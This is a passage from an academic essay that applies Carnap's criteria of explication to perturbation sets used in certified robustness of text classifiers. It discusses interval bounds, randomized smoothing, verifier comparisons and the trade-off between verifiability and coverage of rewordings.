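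A linear layer turns a list of numbers x into Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. If the inputs lie in a box with centre m and radius r (half the width on each coordinate), the outputs lie in a box with

centre Wm + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. A negative weight only changes which end of the input range produces the largest output, so the sign does not affect the radius. Between linear layers, networks usually apply a function that never decreases, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The new range then runs from the function's value at the lower end to its value at the upper end. The text gets a certificate if, after the last layer, the lowest possible score of its label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

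A simple classifier might add up one score per word and answer "positive" if the total is above 0. Suppose "the" and "was" score 0, and the other words score as follows.

| Position | Scores of the permitted words | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | film 0.1, movie 0.1, picture 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| surprisingly | surprisingly 0.2, unexpectedly 0.1, strangely −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| good | good 1.0, decent 0.3, fine 0.5, great 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

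"The film was surprisingly good" scores 1.3. Adding the scores is a linear layer with all weights equal to 1 and b = 0, so the output has centre 0.8 and radius 0.9. It ranges from −0.1 to 1.7, and there is no certificate because part of that range is below 0. The classifier does fail on some of these texts. "The picture was strangely decent" scores −0.1, and the versions with "film" and "movie" score exactly 0, which also counts as negative, so the classifier labels three of the 36 texts negative.

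If we remove "strangely" from its list, the lowest possible score rises to 0.4 and the remaining 24 texts get a certificate. Removing "decent" instead raises the lowest score to 0.1 and certifies the remaining 27. The classifier is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as robust depends on a decision about one word, and the proof method contains no information about whether that word keeps the meaning.

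We could also exclude only the combination "strangely decent". The other 33 texts all score at least 0.1, so the classifier is robust on them, but interval bounds cannot prove it because they consider each position separately. The three lists are unchanged, so the method still returns −0.1.

Boxes lose information in another way when embeddings have several coordinates. Suppose two permitted words have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each word's coordinates add up to 1, but the box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the method allows for any sum from 0 to 2. This slack can grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues reduce it by training the network to keep its worst-case bound low. The network also learns to transform the word vectors so that the permitted words fit more tightly into their boxes. When the team left out this transformation, or applied it only after drawing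 the boxes, certified accuracy on development data did not exceed 52.2%.

A box is also a poor fit for a set that limits the number of changes, because it includes texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore take the region spanned by the original and all texts with one substitution, and stretch it in proportion to the number of changes allowed. In the example, the most damaging single change, replacing "good" with "decent", lowers the score by 0.7. So with one change allowed, the score cannot fall below 0.6, which certifies the 8 texts that the box could not.

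### What the early proofs added to testing

In the published version of their paper, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 IMDB reviews for their best network. An attack that searched for harmful substitutions left the same network 75.0% accurate. The share of reviews that the network classifies correctly in every permitted version must therefore lie between these two figures. For the network trained on extra reworded copies, the figures are 0.3% and 35.2%, so its true robustness is almost unknown. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

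Huang and colleagues could check the true figure directly, because their sets were small enough to run the classifier on every member. For short film reviews with up to three typing errors, they obtained these accuracies:

| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under attack | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On attacked reviews | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

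The network trained on attacked reviews had a failing variant for most of the reviews that had survived the attack, although the attack alone would have made the last two networks seem about equally robust. With up to three synonym substitutions, the difference was much smaller: training on attacked reviews gave 74.6% on the exhaustive check, and training with interval bounds gave 76.5%. How much a proof adds to testing therefore depends on the set. In these experiments it added most for typing errors, which can be defined without a theory of meaning.

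### Voting over random substitutions

Interval bounds require access to the network's internal calculations. Ye and colleagues avoid this with randomized smoothing, which only requires running the classifier. They give each word a voting list, separate from its list of synonyms. To classify a text, they replace each word with a random member of its voting list, record the label that the original classifier gives, and repeat this many times. The most frequent label is the answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original classifier.

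The proof relies on overlap between voting lists. If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", and the two words have nearly the same voting list, most random versions of the altered text could equally well have come from the original. The vote shares therefore cannot differ much. Let q(w) be the smallest fraction of w's voting list that it has in common with the list of any synonym of w. If the attacker may change every word, the share of votes for any label changes by at most

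Q = 1 − q(w₁) × q(w₂) × … × q(w_L).

The attacker can lower the leading label's share by at most Q and raise the runner-up's by at most Q. A lead of more than 2Q therefore guarantees that the leading label stays ahead.

Suppose three words in the film sentence have synonyms and the overlap is 95% for each. Then Q = 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, and with two labels the leading one needs about 64% of the votes. With 14 such words, Q exceeds 0.5 and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Long reviews can still get certificates because many words have the same voting list as their synonyms. Ye and colleagues give a single list to each group of fewer than 100 words connected by chains of synonyms. They also prove that nobody can improve the bound using the vote shares alone.

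There are too many random versions to count, so the team estimates the shares from a sample and applies a statistical test, for example at the 1% level. A text that does not meet the condition then has at most a 1% chance of getting a certificate. This does not mean that each certificate is 99% likely to be correct. If none of 1,000 texts met the condition, about ten might still get unfounded certificates. The theorem about overlap is exact, but applying it to a particular text requires an empirical estimate.

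The method reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. With a smaller convolutional network it reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues in the same setting. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% in their own paper, but the two papers use different synonym lists, so their results are not directly comparable. Certified accuracy varies even more with the task. The convolutional network reached only 24.92% on Amazon product reviews.

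### Newer bounds and large language models

The growth-bound papers of 2025 and 2026 contribute theorems but no comparable certified accuracies, because the figures they call certified are accuracies under attack. Bouri and Saoud prove that an output F of the network satisfies

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ|,

where δⱼ is the change in the j-th input number and Mⱼ is an upper limit on how steeply F responds to it. Bouri and colleagues add a term for curvature, meaning how quickly that steepness itself changes:

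|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

For the same network and the same M, the resulting guarantee cannot be tighter than the earlier one, although the paper describes it as tighter. The added term is never negative, so the longer bound follows from the shorter one. This illustrates why Carnap's criterion cannot be a matter of counting theorems. Penalising curvature during training might still produce more robust networks, but the reported gain on Yahoo! Answers, from 67.3% to 90.7% under one attack, is not evidence of this, because the higher figure leaves out some of the texts. When those are counted, the network withstood the attack on about 57% of texts (90.7% of 63.3%). That is about ten points below the earlier method if the earlier figure covers all sampled texts, as its definition suggests.

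*CluCERT* applies smoothing to large language models that researchers can query but not inspect. The method hides a random selection of words, fills the gaps with similar words, keeps the versions that form the largest cluster in an embedding space, and takes a vote among them. The proof depends on the chance that all the attacker's changes fall on hidden words. If only one word of the five-word film sentence stays visible and the attacker changes one word, the visible word is unchanged with probability 4/5. Vote shares can then shift by at most 0.2, so with two labels the leading one needs more than 70% of the vote for a certificate. If three words stay visible, the shift can reach 0.6 and no certificate is possible.

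With GPT-3.5, the average certified radius (the number of words that may change) was 1.58 for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An earlier method reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92. These figures apply to text from which a language model has removed the less important words.

Taken literally, the guarantee for mathematics problems is absurd. A radius of one lets any word replace another, so the answer would have to stay the same when "5 apples" becomes "6 apples". A gap in the proof may explain this. The proof assumes that the filled-in text depends only on the visible words, but the method takes many of its fillings from WordNet by looking up synonyms of the hidden word, so the fillings can also change when "6" replaces "5". The formula also multiplies the possible shift by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable predictions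 are under changes that preserve meaning. Any value below 1 makes the result depend on an assumption about which changes preserve meaning. The radii are therefore better understood as measurements of stability under similar wording than as theorems about every text within that many word changes.

### Theorems that hold for any list of words

Zoologists found Piscis fruitful because of which animals it covered. The general theorems about perturbation sets do not depend on the sets' members in this way. The formula for boxes would still be valid if someone filled the lists with antonyms or random words, and so would the theorem about overlapping votes, provided its conditions on the lists held. These proofs are possible because the set has a separate list for each position, so they give no reason to prefer a list of good synonyms to a list of bad ones.

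Individual certificates do depend on the words, as the example with "strangely" showed, but each is about one network and one starting text. A certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 reviews implies 742 certificates. Each is a universal statement, and many cover 10³¹ texts or more. Still, they are more like the results of 742 calculations than like laws of zoology, and retraining the network means calculating them all again.

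Certified accuracy gives some evidence about the lists as a whole. If they regularly exchanged "good" for "bad", a network could hardly keep its labels the same under these exchanges and still classify reviews well. Jia and colleagues' best network keeps the same label under all permitted substitutions for about three reviews in four and labels 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, so most of the substitutions probably matter little for the label. The same kind of network reached 89% with normal training. The eight lost points may not all reflect information that the substitutions destroy, since Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of them. Their robust network labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, so it had not learned all it could.

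### Do certificates predict anything outside the set?

To be fruitful as an empirical concept, certified accuracy would have to predict how a classifier behaves on texts that no proof covers, much as a thermometer's readings predict whether water will freeze. Few experiments have tested whether it does, and none appears to use rewordings that people wrote.

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from *Adversarial GLUE*, provides the most direct test. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the answer to a database query. The paper treats a sentence as the database and its words as the records. A text gets a certificate if its leading label scores more than e^(2ε) times as high as any other, where ε sets how much influence a change of words may have. With two labels, the leading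 label must score above about 73% when ε = 0.5 and about 95% when ε = 1.5. On IMDB, almost no reviews qualified when ε was near 1.5.

Wang and colleagues then used texts altered by PWWS, the attack based on WordNet, to measure "conditional accuracy", the share of certified texts whose altered versions the classifier still labelled correctly. The certificates covered only synonyms derived from word vectors, so the attack could use words that no certificate covered. The highest conditional accuracy was 97.2% on IMDB and 71.9% on news stories. The method of Ye and colleagues reached 72.7% and 64.7%. Without a defence, the network labelled 17.2% and 19.4% of the altered texts correctly.

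If the certificates had covered the altered texts, accuracy on those texts should have been close to the nearly 100% achieved on unaltered texts. On news stories, more than a quarter of the certified texts failed. One possible reason is that the attack used a different vocabulary. Another is that the proof assumes that all synonyms of a word have the same list of synonyms, which distances between word vectors do not ensure.

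Certified texts survived the attack more often than altered texts in general, so a certificate has some predictive value. But a network's confidence might predict survival equally well. When an attack on the robust network of Jia and colleagues succeeded, the network's confidence on the original review had usually been low, and it had been above 70% in only 14% of such cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare certified and uncertified texts on which the network was equally confident. The highest conditional accuracies also occurred at large values of ε, which leave fewer texts certified. The team also seems to have generated the altered texts by attacking the undefended network, and such an attack is easier to withstand than one aimed at the defence.

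Other comparisons give different results. Bouri and Saoud list BERT with the defence of Ye and colleagues at 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly below the 10.3% for BERT with no defence. This does not refute the certified accuracy of 87.35%, because TextFooler can use words outside the certified lists and the two figures come from different experiments. But nobody could have predicted the 9.5% from the certified accuracy.

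The same paper seems to show nearly perfect transfer. A network trained with interval bounds was 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9% accurate on IMDB under three attacks that normally take their substitutes from three different sources. The figures may be this close because the researchers restricted all three attacks to the same eight-neighbour lists, which they describe as their experimental setting. If so, the results apply only to the set itself.

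The smoothing methods compared in *CluCERT* show a modest regularity. The method with the smallest average radius was the easiest to attack, and the one with the largest was the hardest. On sentences from film reviews, an attack called TextBugger succeeded 52.3% of the time against the method with the smallest radius and still succeeded 41.3% of the time against the one with the largest. But the comparison covered only three methods, and the researchers computed the radii with GPT-3.5 but attacked a different model, Vicuna.

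In a proper test, people would reword certified and uncertified texts in their own way, and researchers would compare how often the label changed in each group. Until someone runs such a test, certified accuracy could turn out like the quantities Carnap describes, which psychologists defined exactly and then dropped because they found no laws for them.

### Must a fruitful concept lead to laws?

Österblom considers Carnap's criterion too narrow, because generalisations with exceptions can also help scientists predict and explain, and because finding laws is not the only aim of science. On this broader view, a finding that 97% of certified reviews withstand a certain attack would count in a set's favour even though it is not universal. Österblom also discusses alternative standards, including producing new knowledge and answering significant questions, and perturbation sets do much better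 by these. For example, a certificate can settle whether any of 10³¹ versions of a review can change its label, which random testing cannot do. It does not settle whether the classifier will classify the next customer's review correctly.

Another philosophical proposal is to count a concept as more fruitful if the relevant community adopts it. The eight-neighbour rule would then score well, since several teams have adopted it. But this is weak evidence of fruitfulness, because they did so largely to make their results easier to compare with earlier ones, which doesn't show that eight neighbours capture anything about meaning.

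Carnap's remarks are inconsistent on whether fruitfulness or exactness matters more, and the ranking can also affect which perturbation set is better. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) presents explication as a normative account of how concepts should be characterised, and such an account has to give some guidance when the criteria conflict. If exactness comes first, a synonym table is better than "the texts that most readers accept", whatever either one predicts. The vaguer concept could be better if fruitfulness comes first and it predicts more accurately how classifiers fail in use. Österblom instead treats similarity and explicit rules as requirements for being an explication at all, and sharpness, fruitfulness and simplicity as among the qualities that make one good. On this view, a set that has too little to do with sameness of meaning is not an explication, whatever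 theorems can be proved about it, which seems right for the set of all texts with the same number of letters.

The lack of laws may not matter for some purposes. Brun distinguishes explication, which changes concepts to advance a theory, from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons. A company has such a practical reason when it wants a contract to state which substitutions its supplier's classifier must withstand. A word list can serve that purpose well even if nothing else can be predicted from it.

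Jia and colleagues describe robustness to the substitutions as necessary, though not sufficient, for a model that truly understands language. It is necessary only if every text in the set deserves the same label as the original.

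## How simple are the sets, and how do the four criteria pull against each other?

Carnap ranked simplicity last and used it only to break ties. Dutilh Novaes and Reck leave it out of their discussion of explication because they consider it much less important than the other criteria. Simplicity matters more for perturbation sets, because a verifier can work only with sets of certain shapes. If a set is too complicated, the verifier can't produce certificates for it, however well the set matches what readers accept.

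### Short definitions and short laws

Carnap's first measure of simplicity is the form of the definition. By this measure, the simplest sets are those that limit the number of changed words, since they need only a number and a way of dividing a text into words. A cube around a sentence's embedding needs a centre and a radius, which makes 31 numbers in the 30-dimensional space that Casadio and colleagues use for their main experiments. A box in the same space needs two limits for each coordinate, or 60 numbers.

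Synonym tables are harder to rate for simplicity. "The eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5" is a short rule, but it presupposes an embedding. Bouri and colleagues use 300 numbers per word, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 15 million numbers. Whether the definition is simple depends on whether the embedding belongs to it or to the language it is written in. Carnap's method supports the second answer, because the definition of an explicatum may use the whole vocabulary of the target theory, and researchers in this field take embeddings for granted. On that view, a synonym table is nearly as simple as a cube.

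Carnap's second measure is the form of the laws. A certificate has the form f(x′) = f(x) for every kind of set, so only the general theorems behind the certificates can differ in simplicity. Masking has one of the shortest. In *CluCERT*, the basic bound on how far any label's share of the votes can shift is

1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where n is the number of words in the text, s is the number left visible, d is the largest number an attacker may change, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the visible words has changed. With 20 words, two visible and two changed, it is 153/190, or about 0.81, so the shares can shift by at most about 0.19. This bound depends on three whole numbers and on nothing else about the words or the network.

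The curvature bound of Bouri and colleagues is far more complicated. They derive one version for an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. At each step its input consists of the current word, the previous output and the memory, so the theorem needs separate formulas for six kinds of pairs, such as word with word and word with memory. The bound uses the most extreme value of each formula over all possible inputs. A tighter guarantee could justify this complexity, but for the same synonym set the guarantee is no tighter than that of the shorter law of Bouri and Saoud, so Carnap's tie-breaker is enough to choose between them.

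### Shapes that a verifier can handle

A short definition does not guarantee that a verifier can use the set. The tightest natural region around a group of embedded sentences is their convex hull, the smallest region that contains them all and also contains the straight line between any two of its points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. One can define it about as briefly as a box, but computing it can take vastly more work. A zonotope is a compromise between the two. It consists of all points

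c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ, with every λ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a direction with a length. In two dimensions, it might be a slanted parallelogram.

Casadio and colleagues list how the computation needed to construct each shape grows with the number of dimensions m and the number of points or directions p. The last column gives the results of their formulas, which omit constant factors, for the 3,400 questions in the robot data that should get a positive label.

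| Shape | Growth of the cost | With m = 30 and p = 3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | m | 30 |
| Zonotope | m × p | 102,000 |
| Convex hull | p^(m/2) | about 10⁵³ |

The last figure rules out a hull around all the questions, but it is less conclusive for small groups. A sentence and six rewordings make seven points, for which the formula gives nearly 5 trillion. However, the formula describes the worst case for large numbers of points, and seven points in 30 dimensions normally form a shape with only seven flat faces. The greater obstacle for such groups is that most of the leading verifiers accept nothing more complicated than a box.

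In the earlier example, where the two permitted words had embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box allowed the coordinates to sum to anything from 0 to 2. A zonotope with its centre at (0.5, 0.5) and the single direction (0.5, −0.5) is the line segment between the two words, so the sum is always 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same set, because the box around the two words then has one side along that line and no width in the other direction. Casadio and colleagues rotate all their embeddings for this reason, aligning the axes with the directions in which the sentences vary most.

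They also compared shapes and verifiers on 989 regions. Each region surrounds a medical query and rewordings of it by Polyjuice, a language model that produces variations of a sentence. They had trained the network to be robust on these regions.

| Verifier | Shape | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
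| CORA | Box | 29.10% |

With CORA, replacing the boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled the number of proofs. Keeping the boxes but replacing CORA with alpha-beta-CROWN tripled it. CORA and ERAN rely on bounds alone, so a proof fails if the bounds are too loose. Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN can also split the problem into cases. The network has 128 units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. When a unit's input could have either sign, the verifier treats the two signs as separate cases, in each of which the unit is linear. There can be up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, so the verifier uses bounds to discard most of them early. Given enough time, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN should reach the same result on every region, so the six-point gap between them suggests that Marabou left some regions undecided.

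In this comparison, the simplest shape with the strongest verifier beat a finer shape with a weaker one. Casadio and colleagues expect that zonotopes would help the stronger verifiers too. In principle, those verifiers can already handle zonotopes if one adds a linear layer in front of the network that computes c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ and gives the verifier a box of λs. Whether a shape is simple enough therefore depends partly on the software.

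Simple shapes are preferable here because they lead to certificates, so one could defend Carnap's ranking by counting this advantage as fruitfulness. Brun reads Carnap's later writings as letting the task determine the weight of each criterion. On either view, someone choosing a perturbation set has to consider simplicity from the start, not only to break ties, because it determines which sets can have certificates.

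### The cost of a set that is too large or too small

Let S(x) and T(x) be two perturbation sets for the same text, and let T(x) include everything in S(x). If f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in T(x), then the same is true for every x′ in S(x). A certificate for the larger set is therefore also a certificate for the smaller one. When this relation between the sets holds for every text in a test collection,

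number of texts certified for T ≤ number of texts certified for S.

For a fixed classifier, enlarging the sets cannot increase the number of certificates. If S(x) contains only x, every text has a certificate, but no certificate covers a rewording. If T(x) contains all possible texts, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can have any certificates. Bouri and colleagues mention a case between these extremes. ARC, a method that draws a box around the results of programmed changes to a text, becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions grows.

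When a perturbation set leaves out genuine rewordings, nobody knows how the classifier handles them, and the number of certificates does not reflect this uncertainty. Many certified defences assume that the defender has the attacker's list of synonyms, which Bouri and colleagues say is often unrealistic.

Including texts that are not rewordings can prevent a classifier from getting a certificate. Suppose someone adds "bad" to the permitted words for "good" in "The film was surprisingly good". The set grows from 36 texts to 45, and nine of them contain "bad". A classifier that labels those nine correctly gives two different labels within the set, so it cannot have a certificate. One that labels all 45 texts positive gets a certificate despite being wrong about nine of them, so the worse classifier has the higher certified accuracy here. The harm is smaller when the extra text still deserves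 the original label, as "The film was strangely good" does, because a classifier that loses its certificate by mislabelling that text has at least made a real mistake.

One explicatum can have both faults, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck call overgeneration and undergeneration. Their example is first-order Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms also hold for structures they were not meant to describe, and they leave some truths about the whole numbers unprovable. Mathematicians still find them useful for many purposes.

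Carnap wrote of one explication of confirming evidence that being too narrow is a much less serious fault than being too wide. Brun warns against making this a general rule, because Carnap also praised explicata that cover more than the original concept. For perturbation sets, the more serious fault depends on the classifier's job. Casadio and colleagues describe a classifier that screens questions before they reach a chatbot. Within a verified region, it catches every question about whether the user is talking to a machine. If the region is too wide and includes a few unrelated questions, the chatbot will sometimes disclose what it is unnecessarily, which is inconvenient but legal. The company may break the law, however, if the region is too narrow and leaves out a genuine way of asking. Being too wide is the more serious fault when a company verifies that a region contains only safe requests,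 because a dangerous request inside it would pass as safe.

### Proofs against coverage

Casadio and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. Verifiability is the percentage of regions throughout which a verifier proves that the network gives the intended answer. Generalisability is the percentage of a chosen sample of new rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The table gives the results for a network before any robustness training.

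| Data | Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Boxes from word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot questions | One large box | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical queries | Cubes of radius 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
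| Medical queries | Cubes of radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Boxes from Polyjuice | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical queries | One large box | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

The small cubes around the medical queries are almost all verified, yet they contain only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings. Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Making the radius ten times larger multiplies each cube's volume by 10³⁰ and brings in 3,194 rewordings, but ERAN can then prove only one region in twenty. (The paper's prose says that these larger cubes contain up to 48% of new rewordings, but its tables give at most 38.47%.)

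The team drew the large box around all the positive sentences in a dataset, then shrank it to exclude the negative ones. ERAN could not verify it for any network, including those trained on that box. The team also divided the sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each, but even after training, at most 6% of these boxes were verifiable.

A region's volume is a poor guide to how many rewordings it contains. The large box for the robot questions has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the 3,400 boxes from word changes total about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. Yet the large box contains only three percentage points more of the sample, because rewordings cluster near the originals and most of the space in between is empty.

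A user cannot work out from either percentage alone how many rewordings have a guarantee, because a rewording may fall inside a region that nobody has verified. If the rewordings were spread evenly over the regions, multiplying the two percentages would give an estimate. For the robot questions, it comes to about 1.7% with the small cubes, 0.7% with the larger cubes, 5.6% with the boxes from word changes and nothing with the large box. For the medical queries, it comes to about 0.1% with the small cubes, 11% with the larger cubes, 18% with the Polyjuice boxes and nothing with the large box. These rough estimates use Marabou's results where available and ERAN's elsewhere. But the small cubes contain only 1.95% of the robot rewordings and 0.09% of the medical ones, so verifying them cannot guarantee more than that.

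The boxes from word changes did better than the larger cubes on both measures, at nearly the same volume. This is consistent with the containment argument, which applies only when one set includes the other. A cube extends equally far in every direction, whereas a box can be long in the directions where rewordings vary and narrow in the rest. The medical data support this explanation most clearly. The Polyjuice boxes have 200 times the volume of the larger cubes on average, but Marabou verified 61.57% of the boxes and only 37.96% of the cubes. The boxes contained 3,222 new rewordings and the cubes 3,194.

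### What training can buy

The containment argument assumes a fixed classifier, so training a different one can produce more certificates for the same sets. Casadio and colleagues used adversarial training, which moves a point step by step through a region in the direction that increases the network's error, then trains the network to label that point correctly. After this training, Marabou verified 45.12% of the boxes from word changes, up from 11.69%. The regions had not changed, so they still contained 47.67% of the new rewordings. The network's accuracy on ordinary test questions fell only from 93.57% to 92.37%.

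Adding altered sentences to the training data did not have this effect. When the extra examples were sentences with changed words, Marabou verified 11.30% of the same boxes. For the medical queries, extra examples from Polyjuice reduced the share of Polyjuice boxes verified from 61.57% to 38.22%, while adversarial training raised it to 82.24%.

However, adversarial training can make the network flag many questions it shouldn't. In later experiments, the team built boxes from a mixture of character changes, word changes and Vicuna's rewordings. With the largest of their three embedding models, the adversarially trained network missed only 0.2% of the robot questions in the test data. But only 60% of the questions it flagged were about whether the chatbot was a machine, compared with 97% before adversarial training. If half of the test questions were positive, as in the dataset as a whole,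 the network also flagged about two in three of the negative questions. This brings it closer to a classifier that flags everything, which would be perfectly robust on any perturbation set. With the smallest embedding model, the share of flagged questions that were about whether the chatbot was a machine fell only from 96% to 85%.

### How new are the new rewordings?

The sample of new rewordings came from the same kinds of generator as the boxes. For the robot questions, it included eleven kinds of rule-based change, six of which were the word changes used for the boxes. The cubes had no such overlap with the sample, which may explain part of the boxes' lead of 47.67% to 38.47%. The medical sample likewise included changes by Polyjuice.

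In the later experiments, the sample seems to consist of the same rewordings the team used to build the boxes. The paper uses one symbol for both, and its counts of 4,945 character changes, 5,934 word changes and 4,651 Vicuna rewordings of medical queries add up to 15,530, the size of the sample. Every box contains the rewordings that went into it, so a verifier that proves a given share of the boxes covers about the same share of such a sample. The verifier proved 70.61% of the boxes and covered 70.05% of the rewordings.

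The team was surprised that its cosine-similarity filter, which makes the boxes smaller, raised generalisability as well as verifiability. Generalisability rose because these later experiments counted only rewordings inside verified boxes, and filtering increased the share of boxes that were verified. For the medical queries, the filter kept 96.2% of the rewordings, and Marabou then verified 73.47% of the boxes. If each box contained only the rewordings used to build it, the verified boxes would cover 70.7% of the sample, close to the measured 70.6%.

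So the earlier result, that verified medical regions contained 71% of the sampled rewordings, is hardly evidence about wordings that weren't used to build the boxes. For the robot questions, the verified boxes contained about three percentage points more than this calculation predicts, perhaps because many of those questions are so similar that a rewording of one falls inside another's box.

### Must similarity and fruitfulness conflict?

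Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that a conflict between similarity and fruitfulness is built into explication. The new concept has to be similar enough to the old one to concern the same subject and serve the same purposes. But it is fruitful only if it gives people results that they could not have reached, or not as easily, with the old concept, and that requires some mismatch between the two. They conclude that imperfect similarity is "the very goal of a fruitful explication", and call this tension the paradox of adequate formalization.

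Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace this tension to the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford named in 1942. A correct analysis of a concept repeats what we already knew, so an informative one must have changed something and is therefore incorrect. Carnap tried to avoid the paradox by requiring only that the new concept be similar to the old one. Dutilh Novaes and Reck reply that some similarity is still necessary, so the tension remains. When a referee suggested that it was just a matter of trade-offs, they answered that something stronger was involved.

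Their best illustrations are simple formulas that outperform experts. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the prices of mature Bordeaux wines from the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rain of the previous winter. His formula ignores the taste of the young wine, which experts rely on, but it predicted prices more accurately than the market for young wines, which depends largely on expert opinion. This success justified a large departure from the experts' way of judging. Perturbation sets also ignore most of what readers consider when they compare two texts, but they have not yet been tested in a comparable way on rewordings that people wrote.

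The measurements of Casadio and colleagues partly support the argument. When the radius of the cubes grew from 0.005 to 0.05, the cubes contained far more rewordings, but nearly all the proofs were lost. However, the boxes built from word changes contained more rewordings than the larger cubes and also allowed more proofs. Removing "urge" from the substitutes for "recommend" would likewise improve similarity without losing a certificate. Replacing CORA with alpha-beta-CROWN raised the share of proofs from 29% to 88% without changing any region, so similarity stayed the same. These cases look more like a trade-off with room for improvement than a paradox.

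The weak step in the argument is inferring from a difference of some kind that the concept covers different cases. In a footnote, Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain that they mean a difference in the capacity to produce knowledge, not directly a difference in concepts or meanings. A concept can have this extra capacity without covering the wrong cases. Turing's definition of computability seems to match the informal idea exactly, yet it was very fruitful because its exactness let mathematicians prove that no procedure with fixed rules can solve certain problems. Similarly, an exact rule that picked out just the rewordings readers accept would make certificates more useful.

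No such rule is known, and if someone found one, it would probably be too complicated for today's verifiers. Dutilh Novaes and Reck set simplicity aside, but for perturbation sets it explains much of the conflict between the other two criteria. Researchers give up similarity to get a shape that a verifier can handle. The rest of the conflict arises because classifiers misclassify some genuine rewordings, so they lose certificates when a set includes them.

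The argument is still partly right, because a certificate is most valuable when it covers texts that nobody has read, and nobody has checked that all of those texts are rewordings. A set containing only rewordings that people had already judged would be small enough to test text by text, so a proof about it would add little.

### The families of sets side by side

Brun finds no exact rule for balancing Carnap's criteria against each other, so any overall assessment depends on judgement about a particular task. The scores below are judgements for the task of guaranteeing a classifier's answer on texts with the same content as the original, and they would change for another task. Sets of typing errors, for example, score low on similarity here but would score much higher if the task were to withstand misspellings. The sets with the shortest definitions also tend to reflect meaning the least.

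| Family of sets | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym lists | Low to medium: readers mostly keep the label but doubt the meaning, and every rewording of a different length is missing | High: the vectors and limits settle every case, though the cutoffs are arbitrary | Medium: proofs for about three film reviews in four, but weak evidence about wordings outside the lists | High: one list per position, which fits into boxes |
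| Limits on the number of changed words | Low: one change can turn "good" into "bad" | High: membership requires only counting | Low to medium: the theorem is general, but the published radii are only one to four words and the proof has a gap | High: one number defines the set, and three determine the basic bound |
| Typing errors | Low: the sets cover slips of the keyboard and leave out rewording | High: a list of permitted errors and a limit settle every case | Medium to high: proofs exposed failures that attacks had missed | High: a short rule for each letter |
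| Cubes of fixed radius | Low: small cubes miss nearly all rewordings, and larger ones go by distance alone | High: the embedding, the distance and the radius settle every case, though nobody can list the texts | Low: most proofs succeed only where the cubes contain almost nothing new | High: a centre and a radius |
| Boxes around machine-written rewordings | Medium: the boxes allow any length, but annotators rejected or doubted the label of 22% to 30% of Vicuna's robot questions | Medium: each box is exact, but repeating the recipe gives a different box | Medium: after training, proofs for 45% of word-change boxes and over 80% of Polyjuice boxes, but no test on wordings by people | Medium: the shape is simple, but the recipe needs a generator, an embedding and a rotation |

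## What would an adequate definition of meaning-preserving rewording need?

The weaknesses of the existing sets suggest six requirements for a better definition.

1. Its authors state what it is for and whose reading counts.
2. It relates whole sentences in their context, not isolated words.
3. Anyone who has the definition can run a test that decides whether a text belongs to the set.
4. No chain of permitted rewordings connects two texts with different correct labels.
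5. Its authors measure over-inclusion and under-inclusion on texts that they did not use to build the set, and report how far readers agreed.
6. A verifier can work with the resulting set.

### Reasons for the requirements

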